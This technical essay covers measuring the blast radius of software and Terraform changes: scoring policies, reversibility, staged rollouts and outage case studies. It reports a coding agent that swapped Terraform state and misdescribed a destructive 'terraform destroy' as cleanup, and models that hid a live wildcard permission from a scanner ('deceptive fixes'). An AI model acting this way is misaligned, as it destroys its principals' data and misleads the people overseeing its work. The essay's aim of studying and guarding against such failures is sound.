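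TDAD ranks tests by how closely they relate to the edited code. The score is 70% a fixed weight for the type of link and 30% a confidence value. A test that directly exercises the edited code scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965. One that reaches it through a chain of calls scores 0.66, and one that only imports the edited file scores 0.49. Alonso and colleagues chose these constants by judgement and then adjusted them by automated trial and error.

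In the main experiment, a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems in Python projects. The model is small enough to run on consumer hardware. Without TDAD, its patches broke 562 of 9,245 previously passing tests (6.08%). With TDAD, they broke 155 of 8,536 (1.82%). Telling the agent to write tests first, without listing the existing tests at risk, raised the rate to 9.94%.

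The improvement from 6.08% to 1.82% depends almost entirely on two tasks, which account for 402 of the 562 failures. Without those two tasks, the rates would be 1.81% for the ordinary agent and 1.74% for the agent with TDAD. Excluding them is harsh, since preventing a few very destructive patches is a reasonable purpose for such a tool. But on one of the two tasks, the agent with TDAD avoided the damage by submitting no patch. It left 26 of the 100 tasks without a patch, compared with 14 for the ordinary agent, and solved 29 instead of 31.

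The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall. It was 26 of 86 without TDAD and 25 of 74 with it. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test. That is fair, but many of those 322 failures may have had one cause. The paper includes no significance tests. A second experiment, with another model and 25 tasks, can't show whether TDAD reduces breakage because no patch broke anything with or without it.

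A more capable agent gained little from similar information. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin et al., 2026) tested five kinds of repository map with Claude Code running the small model Haiku 4.5. One map let the agent request an estimate of a change's blast radius. The agent solved 49.0% of 253 SWE-bench Pro tasks without a map, and from 44.3% to 50.6% with one, depending on the kind. A patch that broke an existing test counted as a failure, so a large drop in regressions would probably have raised these scores. The maps mainly saved money, because the agent processed 17–26% less text.

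Such savings are not guaranteed. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and a simpler open-source agent a tool called CodeGraph, which looks up code and its dependencies on request. The tool did not consistently stop the agents from rereading code, and in the worst case it raised the cost of a task by 28%. An agent can also finish its work without querying such a tool, so a team that wants impact analysis on every change should run the analysis automatically when the change arrives.

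### Links that an import graph misses

This assumes that the graph contains the dependencies that matter. Suppose `reports`, in the five-module shop, reads the database table directly instead of importing `storage`. A programmer then edits `storage` so that it saves prices in cents instead of dollars, and updates `orders` to match. BR({storage}) is now {storage, orders, web}, so the measured reach has fallen from 80% of the modules to 60%. But `reports` still depends on the table and now prints sales totals a hundred times too high. No test fails unless it covers both modules.

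Shared tables are one of several links that leave no import behind.

| Hidden link | How a change can break it | Where a tool can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection (the program builds a function's name as text while running, then calls it) | A rename misses the call, and the program still builds | Recordings of which functions ran |
| Configuration value | Someone edits a setting, and distant functions that read it behave differently | The setting's name in the source code |
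| Shared database table | One service changes what a column means, and another misreads it | Table names in database queries |
| Message format | The sender renames a field, and the receiver finds it empty | The file that defines the format, or samples of real messages |
| Metric name | A program renames a measurement, and an alert based on the old name never fires | Names in the alert rules, matched against names in the code |

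Reflection matters for Change A because the codemod may rename `handle_refund` wherever that name appears, but it cannot find places where the program builds the name by joining `handle_` and `refund`. A static graph has no arrow there, so it gives no warning either. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that Assay misses reflection, generated code and imports chosen at run time. They recommend that such tools report what share of the real dependencies they find in each repository.

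Renaming a metric is dangerous because the alerts that depend on it fail silently. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) describes how this happens in Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system. Engineers usually keep the alert rules in a different repository from the code that produces the measurements. After a rename, a rule that uses the old name matches no data, and Prometheus treats that as a normal result instead of an error. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wrote a tool called pint to catch such rules.

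Seedat also recounts two large outages in which the missing dependency link was outside the application's source code. On 8 March 2023, an automatic security update to the operating system deleted network routes on servers at Datadog, a monitoring company, and took roughly 50–60% of the servers offline. The update arrived through the base image, the copy of the operating system from which the company starts each server, and no application's code referred to it.

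On 23 November 2022, RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for mobile apps, switched to a newer version of its database engine. Most of its backend systems failed because the new database lacked the statistics it needed to plan queries. In rehearsals, the company had checked the data and read speed but had never replayed writes.

Many of these links can be recovered because engineers have already written them down. Seedat proposes one small extractor for each source. Deployment files specify the image each service runs on, database queries contain table names, and alert rules contain metric names. Each match becomes an ordinary arrow in the graph, so the backward search works as before. The extractors fail when a program builds a name at runtime or when two tables share a key that nobody declared. For those cases, Seedat suggests using project history and similar wording to propose candidate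 links, and leaves message queues to future work.

Seedat combines the two kinds of evidence in one score:

impact = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*p*

Here *s* is how closely an item's wording resembles the changed item's, *p* is the impact that arrives along the arrows (unrelated to the probability *p* in the expected-harm formula), and λ sets the balance between them. The impact shrinks at each step. If it halved, a change to a payment-timeout requirement would pass an impact of 0.5 to the timeout setting, 0.25 to the function that reads it, and 0.125 to the function that completes the order, even though that function's text contains no mention of a timeout.

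In a toy payment system with 13 items and five test changes, using arrows alone gave a precision of 93% and a recall of 79%. An equal blend found every affected item, but its precision fell to 45%. Seedat presents these figures only as an illustration.

The score also has a drawback as a measure of reach, because each item divides its impact among its dependents. If 700 services use the library in Change B, each receives 1/700 of the impact, although the new timeout applies in full to every service that relies on the default. The score can help a reviewer decide where to look first within one change, but a plain count of BR(Δ) is better for comparing the reach of different changes.

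### The four changes by reach

The table scores the four changes at an imaginary company with 1,000 modules. The figures are invented. The last column adds arrows for shared tables, settings and other hidden links.

| Change | Modules edited | Reach through imports | Reach with hidden links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| B: timeout | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| C: database | 0 | 0 | 300 |
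| D: rewrite | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Reach separates B from D, which size could not do. The figure for B is somewhat too high, because an import graph includes services that set their own timeout, but even half of 700 would stand out. A still ranks first because the method counts a harmless rename like any other edit. If the company required human approval for any change that reaches more than 100 modules, measuring reach by imports alone would flag A and B for review but not C and D.

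C has a reach of zero through imports because the Terraform file is not part of any module. Linking each service to the tables it uses raises C's reach to 300, enough to send it to a reviewer. But the reach would be the same if C only added a label to the database. The reviewer has to read Terraform's plan to find out that C will destroy the data and which other cloud resources depend on that database.

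## Infrastructure changes: scoring a Terraform plan

A Terraform plan is better to score than the code edit that produced it, because the plan lists what Terraform will do to each resource. Terraform can also save the plan as structured data, so a short program can count the deletions, weight them by how much damage they could do, and hold back any plan that scores too high. Such a program is easy to write, but it is also easy to write one that mistakenly approves the deletion of a database.

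### What a plan contains

Terraform builds a plan by comparing the configuration (the files that engineers edit) with the state, its own record of the resources it already manages. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes the saved form of the result (HashiCorp is the company behind Terraform). Its central part is a list of resources, including those that will stay as they are. Each entry gives:

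- the type of resource, such as `aws_instance` for a server on AWS
- the action, which is to create, read, update or delete the resource, or to do nothing
- the resource's settings before and after the change
- any settings whose new values Terraform cannot know yet
- for most replacements, the settings that made the replacement necessary.

A replacement appears as two actions, a deletion and a creation, so a program that searches for deletions also finds replacements. The entry for Change C would show both actions and the setting that caused them. Some settings on a live database can change in place, while changing others forces Terraform to build a new database. A reviewer who sees only the edited line has to know which kind of setting it changes.

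A rename can look harmless in the text and still produce a destructive plan. Change A renames a function, which is usually harmless. If the codemod had instead renamed a database in the Terraform files, Terraform would plan to delete the database and create a new one. Terraform identifies each resource by its address, which includes that name, so the old address would appear only in the state and the new address only in the configuration. The author can prevent this by adding a `moved` block, a few lines that link the old name to the new one. The plan then shows no action for the database, even though the edit is longer.

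A plan can also contain changes that nobody wrote. If an engineer enlarges a server by hand during an emergency, the configuration still has the old size, and the next plan will probably include shrinking the server back, even if the plan was made for an unrelated edit. Terraform lists such differences separately as drift. *Plan policy*, from Spacelift, a company that runs Terraform for other organisations, recommends the plan as the best place to enforce rules because only policies at that stage have access to the actual changes.

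### Scoring a plan with Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that checks data against rules. Its Terraform tutorial contains a complete scoring policy, in which the approval threshold is a variable called `blast_radius`. The policy counts the deletions, creations and modifications for each type of resource and multiplies each count by a weight:

score = sum over resource types of (*w*ₔ × deletions + *w*ₙ × creations + *w*ₘ × modifications)

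Only two types, the server and the auto-scaling group, have weights. An auto-scaling group is a set of identical servers that AWS enlarges or shrinks as demand changes.

| Resource type | Delete (*w*ₔ) | Create (*w*ₙ) | Modify (*w*ₘ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-scaling group | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Server | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The policy automatically approves a plan that scores below 30 and doesn't change identity and access management (IAM), the AWS system that controls who may do what.

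The tutorial's first plan creates one auto-scaling group, one server, and a launch configuration, which is the template the group uses to create servers. The group adds 10 to the score and the server adds 1. The launch configuration has no weight, so the total is 11 and the policy approves the plan. The second plan creates two more groups, which raises the score to 3 × 10 + 1 = 31. This is just over the threshold, so the policy rejects the plan.

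The weights are reasonable for these two types. A plan can delete at most two servers (20 points), because a score of exactly 30 fails. It can create up to 29. Replacing a server adds 11 points, so a plan can replace at most two. Deleting one auto-scaling group puts the score far over the limit.

### What the tutorial policy misses

The policy gets the most important change wrong. The table of weights has no entry for databases, so deleting one adds nothing to the score. Change C therefore scores 0 and goes through without review, as would a plan that deleted a hundred databases.

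The auto-scaling group in the tutorial runs four servers and has a minimum size of one. If an engineer, or an agent trying to save money, set both numbers to zero, every server in the group would shut down. Terraform records this as one modification, so the score is 1. Deleting the group has the same effect on users but scores 100.

The IAM check has a different fault. It looks for resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but Terraform's permission resources have longer names, such as `aws_iam_user` and `aws_iam_access_key` in Spacelift's documentation. Pulumi (2026), which makes a competing tool, lists more than 30 kinds of IAM resource for AWS, and none is plain "IAM". According to pkg.go.dev, Pulumi's package derives from Terraform's AWS provider, the plug-in that defines these types. The check therefore appears never to fire on a real plan. IAM resources also have no weights, so a plan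 that gives every employee administrator rights would score 0 and pass.

A fourth weakness is that the policy scores each plan separately. Someone could remove 100 servers in 50 plans of two servers each, and every plan would score 20.

OPA's policy is a teaching example. The tutorial openly simplifies, for instance by using the same threshold for every user, and says that a real policy could also use the Terraform state or live data about servers. But people copy examples, and Tessl's site has a version titled "Blast Radius Control" with the same weights, threshold and `aws_iam` entry. Its listed author is an infrastructure security team with a placeholder email address. A team that installed this version unchanged would have a control that ignores changes to databases.

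### Repairing the policy

The first fix is to give a high default weight to every resource type the team has not listed. If deleting an unlisted resource adds 100 points, and creating or modifying one adds 10, a person always reviews the deletion, so leaving a type off the list takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of risking the loss of a database. The default should apply only to resources that will be created, modified or deleted, since the plan also lists resources that will not change. At first, reviewers will see many harmless deletions, but the team can lower the weight for particular types as it learns which ones are safe.

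Some changes need a hard rule as well as a score. Any plan that deletes or replaces a stateful resource, which holds data a fresh copy would not have, should go to a person. Examples are a database, a disk or a storage bucket. The default weight already catches Change C, with 100 points for the deletion and 10 for the creation, but someone could later lower the weight without thinking of that case. For permissions, the rule should match every resource type that begins with `aws_iam_`, as well as permissions that AWS keeps elsewhere, such as the access policy on a storage bucket.

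Scoring a capacity change requires the settings from before and after it. One method is to multiply the deletion weight by the fraction of servers the plan removes. Cutting a group from four servers to none then scores 1 + 100 × 4/4 = 101, while cutting it from four to three scores 1 + 100 × 1/4 = 26 and still passes. A fixed minimum capacity, like the one AWS added to its tool after the 2017 storage outage, would also stop someone from taking the group below that minimum by removing servers two at a time.

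The table compares the tutorial policy with a version that has these repairs.

| Plan | Tutorial score | Tutorial decision | Repaired score | Repaired decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create one group, one server and one launch configuration | 11 | Approve | 21 | Approve |
| The same, with three groups | 31 | Refuse | 41 | Send to a person |
| Cut a group from four servers to none | 1 | Approve | 101 | Send to a person |
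| Add a label to a production database | 0 | Approve | 10 | Approve |
| Give an existing user administrator rights | 0 | Approve | 10 | Send to a person (permissions rule) |
| Change C: replace a production database | 0 | Approve | 110 | Send to a person (stateful-resource rule) |

Scoring the plan thus distinguishes Change C from the harmless label change on the same database, which counting dependent modules could not do. Changes A, B and D do not touch infrastructure, so they produce no Terraform actions and this method cannot score them.

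Weights can also depend on the environment. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, divides resources into workspaces, each with its own state. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, an OPA policy there receives the workspace's name and tags as well as the plan. A team could multiply every score by 0.1 in workspaces tagged "test", so that deleting an auto-scaling group scores 10 points there and 100 in production. The policy input also shows whether the run is meant to destroy everything in the workspace, which is an obvious case for a hard rule. The rule for stateful resources should apply in every workspace, because a production database that someone created in a test workspace would have its score reduced too.

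Spacelift's policies can also check whether a person or a machine started the run. That would allow a stricter threshold for coding agents, but only if the agents have their own accounts, because a run that an agent starts through an engineer's login appears to come from the engineer.

The remaining fix is to count what depends on each resource. Deleting a network is worse if 50 servers use it than if none do. The saved plan includes the configuration, where one resource's settings may refer to another resource, so a program can trace these references backwards as it does imports between modules. Harness' *IaCM Blast Radius Agent* documents a commercial tool that combines this kind of graph with a language model, which scores the whole plan from 1 to 10 and summarises the main risks. Engineers can follow the graph up to three steps from any resource, and a team can require approval above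 a chosen score. Harness gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how often a dangerous plan gets a low score. References in the configuration also don't show dependencies outside it, such as an application in another repository that connects to the database. Finding those requires the kinds of extractor that Seedat proposes for hidden links.

A team should test its rules on plans that ought to fail, because even official examples contain mistakes. One policy in HashiCorp's OPA documentation is supposed to limit databases to 128 gigabytes, but it rejects any size other than exactly 128, so a smaller database fails. It also checks only databases that Terraform will create, update or leave alone. Terraform lists a replacement as a deletion and a creation, in either order, so a replacement database of any size passes. A few made-up plans would expose both faults, and OPA has a command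 for running such tests.

### When a plan fails the policy

The effect of a failed rule depends on its enforcement level. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* describes two levels for OPA rules. An advisory rule prints a message and lets the run continue, which is little protection if an agent applies its own plans. A mandatory rule stops the run, but any user with permission to manage overrides can let it proceed. The mandatory level suits a blast-radius score well, since the aim is usually to require a person's approval rather than forbid the change. The tutorial policy would need a small conversion first, because it returns "true" for an acceptable plan, while HCP Terraform expects a list of violations and treats an empty list as a pass.

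Other rules should have no exceptions, such as Spacelift's example of a ban on creating permanent AWS access keys. Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, therefore has three levels: advisory, soft mandatory (which authorised users can override) and hard mandatory (which they normally can't).

An administrator can allow overrides for a whole group of policies, including hard mandatory ones, because the group setting takes precedence over each policy's level. HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results* describes a second exception, which depends on whether HCP Terraform runs Sentinel policies as policy checks or policy evaluations. Hard mandatory policies cannot be overridden when run as checks, but evaluations treat them as ordinary mandatory policies, which can be overridden. A team that relies on a hard mandatory policy should therefore confirm the mode and the group setting, then test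 the policy by trying to override it.

Spacelift rules can either deny a plan, which fails the run, or warn about it. A warning never fails the run, but if the change would otherwise deploy automatically, a single warning holds it for a person to review. Warnings suit scores better than denials do, because a reviewer can still approve a plan that should go ahead.

### What a plan cannot show

Some values, such as a new AWS server's identifier and network address, do not exist until Terraform creates the resource, so the plan marks them as unknown. In the OPA tutorial's first plan, the server's unknown settings include its security groups, the firewall rules that decide who can connect to it. A reviewer of that plan can see that Terraform will create a server but not who will be able to reach it.

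Unknown values can also cause a rule to miss a violation without warning. Another of HashiCorp's example policies rejects any security group that accepts connections from the whole internet, by searching the planned settings for `0.0.0.0/0`, the range that covers every address. If the range comes from a resource that does not exist yet, the planned settings have no value for it, so the rule finds no match. The safe approach is to require review whenever a setting that a rule depends on has an unknown value.

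A change may also need more than one round of planning and applying. The saved plan's `complete` field is false when applying the plan will not be enough to reach the configuration the author wants. The next round produces a new plan, which needs its own score. Resources can also include scripts that run when Terraform creates them. The plan includes the script's text, but the list of actions does not show what the script will do.

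The infrastructure may change between scoring a plan and applying it. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply it later, so a team should apply the same file it scored. If the team runs a new plan at the end instead, Terraform may carry out actions that nobody scored.

The most serious limitation is that Terraform can calculate the list of actions correctly but from the wrong state. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of existing resources and plans to create them all again. If the file belongs to a different set of resources, Terraform can delete things the author never meant to touch.

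### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Both problems with state occurred on one evening in February 2026, when a coding agent destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers. Fortune (2026) reported the case, and Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under his newsletter name, alexeyondata.

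Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. Claude had advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he decided to manage both in the same Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers recently, and the state file was still on the old one.

At around 10 p.m., Claude ran a plan and began to apply it. Grigorev noticed a long list of resources to create, although the infrastructure already existed. He asked why, learned that Terraform had no record of it, and stopped the run, but some duplicates had already been created. He told Claude to find and delete only the duplicates, using the AWS command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources.

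Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev did not notice. Claude then wrote that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Terraform had created the duplicates, so this sounded sensible to Grigorev, and he let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform, along with the automatic backups. One database table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

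The first plan was wrong because the state was missing, but its length was a useful warning. Under the repaired weights, creating three unlisted resources would have been enough to send the plan to a human reviewer. For the second operation, the old state was in place, so Terraform would have correctly listed the production database for deletion. The agent wrongly described the job as a clean-up of duplicates, but a rule for stateful resources would have caught the deletion regardless of that description.

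The tutorial policy might well have approved the destruction, because it assigns no weight to the database, the network, the load balancers or the cluster that ran the application. Grigorev also lost a bastion host, a server through which administrators connect. If that was the only ordinary server and there were no auto-scaling groups, the score would have been 10.

Even a good policy helps only if every plan has to be checked against it. Claude ran Terraform directly from Grigorev's computer with automatic approval, so a hosted policy service would not have received the plan. A team can prevent this by giving only the hosted service the credentials that can delete production resources. Grigorev chose a stricter arrangement. He moved the state to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every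 plan and runs it himself.

He blames himself, not the agent, and the same sequence could have happened to a tired engineer working alone. We also can't estimate from one case how often this happens. But it shows that, within a single task, an agent can change the Terraform state, choose the command and misdescribe what the command is for, while the person watching sees only the description.

### Infrastructure code that AI agents write

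The best available data on how agents behave in ordinary infrastructure work comes from public repositories. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests, most of them for Terraform, from January 2025 to May 2026. They separated pull requests made by people from those made by automatic update programs and AI agents. Agents opened fewer than 100 pull requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 a month by May 2026.

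Most of the agent pull requests came from developers' own accounts, and the researchers recognised them only by traces in the commits, such as a co-author line with the agent's name. In the rest, an agent opened the pull request or was named in its description. Two language models then labelled 231,151 of the pull requests by what each did to the infrastructure, and the researchers checked samples by hand and corrected the percentages for the errors they found.

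| Measure | People | Agents, traces only in commits | Agents, openly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Merged | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Merge rate relative to people in the same repository | – | 4.0 points lower | 10.4 points lower |
| Broadens permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| May destroy a stateful resource (tentative) | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

Agents' pull requests are about four times as long as people's, so a limit on lines would send more of them to review. It is much less clear whether they are more dangerous. The higher rate of broadened permissions in the middle column could result from labelling error and sampling, and Barrak and colleagues do not treat it as established.

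The last row is only very weak evidence in favour of agents. The 240 pull requests on which the researchers tested the labels included only three that could destroy a stateful resource, too few to tell how often the model misses such changes. The model also worked from the text of the edit and the description, without a Terraform plan, so it could easily miss a replacement like Change C. Running the plans would give much better evidence, but it would require access to the state, which public repositories should not contain.

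Barrak and colleagues suggest that teams might delegate changes to the settings of existing resources, because maintainers merge such changes from agents about as often as from people and the risk labels are fairly rare. They describe their criteria for delegation as exploratory. A team should not use them to skip review, since Change C also changes the settings of an existing resource. By the study's tentative labels, 7.5% of agents' changes in this group may destroy something stateful. For additions to existing modules, which the study marks for targeted review, the more common risk is broader permissions, which 24.1% of agents' additions introduced.

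A second comparison used 2,645 pairs of AWS pull requests. Each pair had one by an agent and one by a person, from the same repository at about the same time. The researchers looked for six signs of wasteful or poorly organised infrastructure. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people in 10.3%. These signs are mostly not safety faults, but the most common was a configuration that did not keep its state in shared storage, which is how the trouble at DataTalks.Club began. It appeared in 7.7% of the agents' pull requests and 7.6% of the people's, so it would be worth checking for shared state in everyone's work.

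An agent repairing a security fault can satisfy a check without removing the fault. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave three models Terraform files with a warning from Checkov, a program that scans such files for insecure settings. Each model had one attempt at each repair, and 96 of each model's repairs were tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the warning disappeared in 83.3% of cases, but only 10.4% of the repaired files were free of all Checkov warnings and 39.6% produced a valid plan. Many of the plans failed because the test environment lacked components that the original projects needed.

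Reviewers then read the repairs whose plans they could compare with the original. Gemini removed the warning but left the fault in place in 10 of 14 such repairs to real projects. GPT-4o did so in 9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8. In nearly all of Gemini's cases, the fault was a permission that applied to every resource in the account. Gemini had rearranged the text so that the scanner no longer recognised the permission, but it remained in force. Alsaid and colleagues call these repairs deceptive fixes, though the experiment doesn't show that the models intended to deceive.

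The rate of 10 in 14 overstates the problem. Nine of the ten cases involve the same Checkov rule, so they are more like one repeated failure than separate ones. When the researchers supplied the missing components, they could compare another 31 of Gemini's repairs to real projects. They found no deceptive fixes among them, which lowers the rate to 10 in 45. They also found none among 23 repairs to files in which they had planted a fault. All three models are old by now, and the prompts did not explain what the rule was meant to prevent.

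The failure is still relevant to plan scoring because the rules that protect permissions often search for a pattern in the text. The tutorial's search for `aws_iam` misses every real permission resource, and a rule that looks for a wildcard in one position misses the same wildcard in another. Alsaid and colleagues recommend using a tool that calculates effective permissions to compare what each user and program can do before and after the change. They also recommend human review of any repair that touches highly privileged resources or adds new warnings. Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes added a new warning, so rerunning every Checkov rule, not just the one that had failed, would have given a team a reason to look again.

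## Reversibility and gradual release

A Terraform plan lists what a change will destroy, but the harm also depends on how much the company can restore and how fast. How easily a change can be reversed depends on what it altered.

| What the change altered | How to restore it | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Revert the change and deploy the old version | Usually nothing |
| Configuration | Put the old value back | Usually nothing |
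| Data | Copy it from a backup | Whatever users entered after the backup |
| Messages already sent | Send a correction or a refund | People may already have acted on the first message |

One fault often has several effects, and reverting the code may not undo all of them. If a shop's new code miscalculates a discount, a revert corrects new orders within minutes. Orders already in the database still have the wrong price, and customers have already received their confirmation emails.

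### Stopping the damage and repairing it

In February 2026, Cloudflare took five times as long to repair an outage as to stop its cause. According to Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, a new clean-up task was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task queried a server for the blocks awaiting deletion but left one value empty, so the server returned every block. The task began deleting them at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those customers had brought to Cloudflare, and services on those addresses had become unreachable.

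Turning off the task did not restore the addresses already withdrawn. Some customers restored their own service by switching their addresses back on in Cloudflare's control panel. This did not work for about 300 blocks of addresses, which had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers finished restoring these blocks at 23:03, more than four hours after stopping the task.

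The recovery time *T* in the expected-harm formula therefore has three parts:

*T* = time to notice + time to stop the damage + time to restore what it destroyed

A revert shortens only the second part. When the fault is only in the code, the third part is close to zero, so engineers get used to treating a revert as a complete fix.

### Changing a database in steps

A schema migration is a set of commands that alters a database's structure, such as its tables and columns. Suppose a shop stores customers' phone numbers as free text, and a developer wants a column of plain digits that a texting service can use. The quickest migration converts every number and deletes the old column. If the conversion drops extensions such as "ext. 12", the shop has lost them. Reverting the code then makes things worse, because the old code looks for a column that no longer exists.

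Migration tools have traditionally done little to prevent this. Prisma, which sells database software, describes a migration as a file of commands that run in order with no verification. It also warns about development commands that make a database match the structure recorded in the code, deleting any data that no longer fits. An agent can mistake these for a normal way to update a live database. Prisma is promoting its own safer version, but the warning applies to its existing commands as well as its competitors'.

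A team can save a snapshot of the database with each version of the code and restore the two together, so that the old code works again. Neon, another database company, recommends this for apps that agents build. But restoring the snapshot also discards every order that customers placed after it was taken, so this approach suits an app in development much better than a busy shop.

The safer method, often called expand and contract, adds the new structure first and removes the old one last.

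| Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column for the digits | Delete the empty column |
| 2. Deploy code that writes each new number to both columns | Revert the code |
| 3. Convert the existing numbers and copy them to the new column | Clear the new column |
| 4. Deploy code that reads the new column but still writes to both | Revert the code |
| 5. After a waiting period, stop using the old column and delete it | Restore a backup, without anything entered since |

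Step 2 comes before step 3 so that numbers entered during the copying reach both columns. If a customer complains about a missing extension after step 4, the team goes back to reading the old column, which is still up to date. The team then corrects the conversion and repeats step 3.

Steps 1 to 4 can go through ordinary review, but a hard rule requires a person to review step 5. The reviewer mainly has to check whether anything still reads the old column, including programs that query the database directly. One easy test is to rename the column for a week before deleting it. A forgotten program will then fail while the data still exists, although one that runs once a quarter could be missed.

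The method takes five changes instead of one, and a team should not count on an agent to choose it unprompted. An automatic check can reject any migration that adds one column and deletes another in the same change.

### Releasing to a few users first

Gradual release limits the harm from faults that tests and reviewers missed. A company gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for errors, and increases the share only if nothing looks wrong. It can do this with a canary release, or install the code everywhere behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the new behaviour on for one group at a time.

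If *N* is the number of users, *s*ₖ the share exposed at stage *k*, and *t*ₖ the time the fault runs at that stage, then

harm ≈ *N* × (*s*₁*t*₁ + *s*₂*t*₂ + …)

For a fault caught in the first stage, this is just the share exposed times the users times the time to detect it. With a million users and a fault found in ten minutes:

- at 1% exposure, 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 100,000 user-minutes, or about 1,700 user-hours
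- at 100% exposure, 1 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10,000,000 user-minutes, or about 167,000 user-hours.

If the fault costs each user only part of the service, both figures shrink by the same proportion.

The hundredfold reduction in failures holds only if engineers notice the fault as quickly at 1% exposure as at full exposure. They often take longer, because fewer users produce fewer errors. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a minute, the fault breaks one request in 10,000, and engineers need to see ten failures before they suspect anything. That takes one minute at full exposure and 100 minutes at 1%, and ten requests have failed either way. The smaller release helps afterwards, while engineers look for the cause, because one more request fails every ten minutes instead of ten every minute.

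Gradual release protects even less against slow faults. A company might hold a new version at 1%, 10% and 50% of users for an hour each and then give it to everyone. If the version gradually uses up each machine's memory and fails after a day, the exposure before anyone notices is equivalent to all users running it for 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 21 hours, or about 21.6 hours. Without the stages it would have been 24 hours, so they reduce exposure by only 10%. Keeping the version at 1% for the whole day would cut the figure to 0.24 hours, but every change would then take at least a day longer to reach users.

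Silent faults can pass through every stage of a gradual release, however long each stage lasts. The conversion that drops phone extensions produces no error message, so the error rate stays normal as the rollout grows from 1% to 100%. Comparing the output of the old and new versions on the same records would catch the fault, and counting failed calls to customers might too.

### Configuration that reaches everyone at once

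Some faults also stay hidden until something else changes. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, a page by the Google Cloud customer Ventrata (2025), reproduces Google's report on its worldwide outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Part of the new code would crash on blank fields, but no policy used that part yet, so the region-by-region release went smoothly.

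Then someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40. In some large regions, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they all depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

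Google concluded that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, its test environment. This seems right only if someone had also tried a policy there that used the new code, because otherwise the flag would have turned on code that nothing ran. Google also promised to copy such data in stages, with time to detect problems, which addresses the spread more directly.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 started with a gradual change. Engineers were widening access permissions on a database, a few machines at a time. The new permissions caused one query to return duplicate rows. An automatic job ran that query every five minutes to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the detector could take at most 200. The version with duplicate rows exceeded that limit, went to every machine on the network, and crashed the software that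 handles customers' traffic.

According to Cloudflare (2025), an automated test found the problem three minutes after the first errors, but the main repair took three hours. The gradual permission change contributed to the delay. The job produced a good or bad file depending on which database machine it ran on, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. If each new file had gone to 1% of machines for five minutes before the rest, the test would probably have caught the bad one before it reached the other 99%.

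A second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network, according to the company's resilience plan (2025). Engineers were gradually releasing one change when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Customer traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a global configuration system that, Cloudflare acknowledges, "does not perform gradual rollouts". A reviewer reading only the text of the edit that turned off the tool would have had little reason to worry.

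The table measures each delay from the start of the harm.

| Outage | Noticed | Main cause stopped | Fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | up to 2 h 40 min in one large region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 h 7 min |

Configuration changes often skip gradual release because, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out, staging every configuration file is a lot of work that nobody notices when it succeeds. Fast release is also useful in itself. For example, Cloudflare updates its bot detector every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly.

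Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that by May 2026 most of the company's internal configuration changes went out in stages, with automatic rollback if errors rose. Its software should also now reject a file it cannot read and keep using the last good one. Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic, which is plausible but is the company's own assessment.

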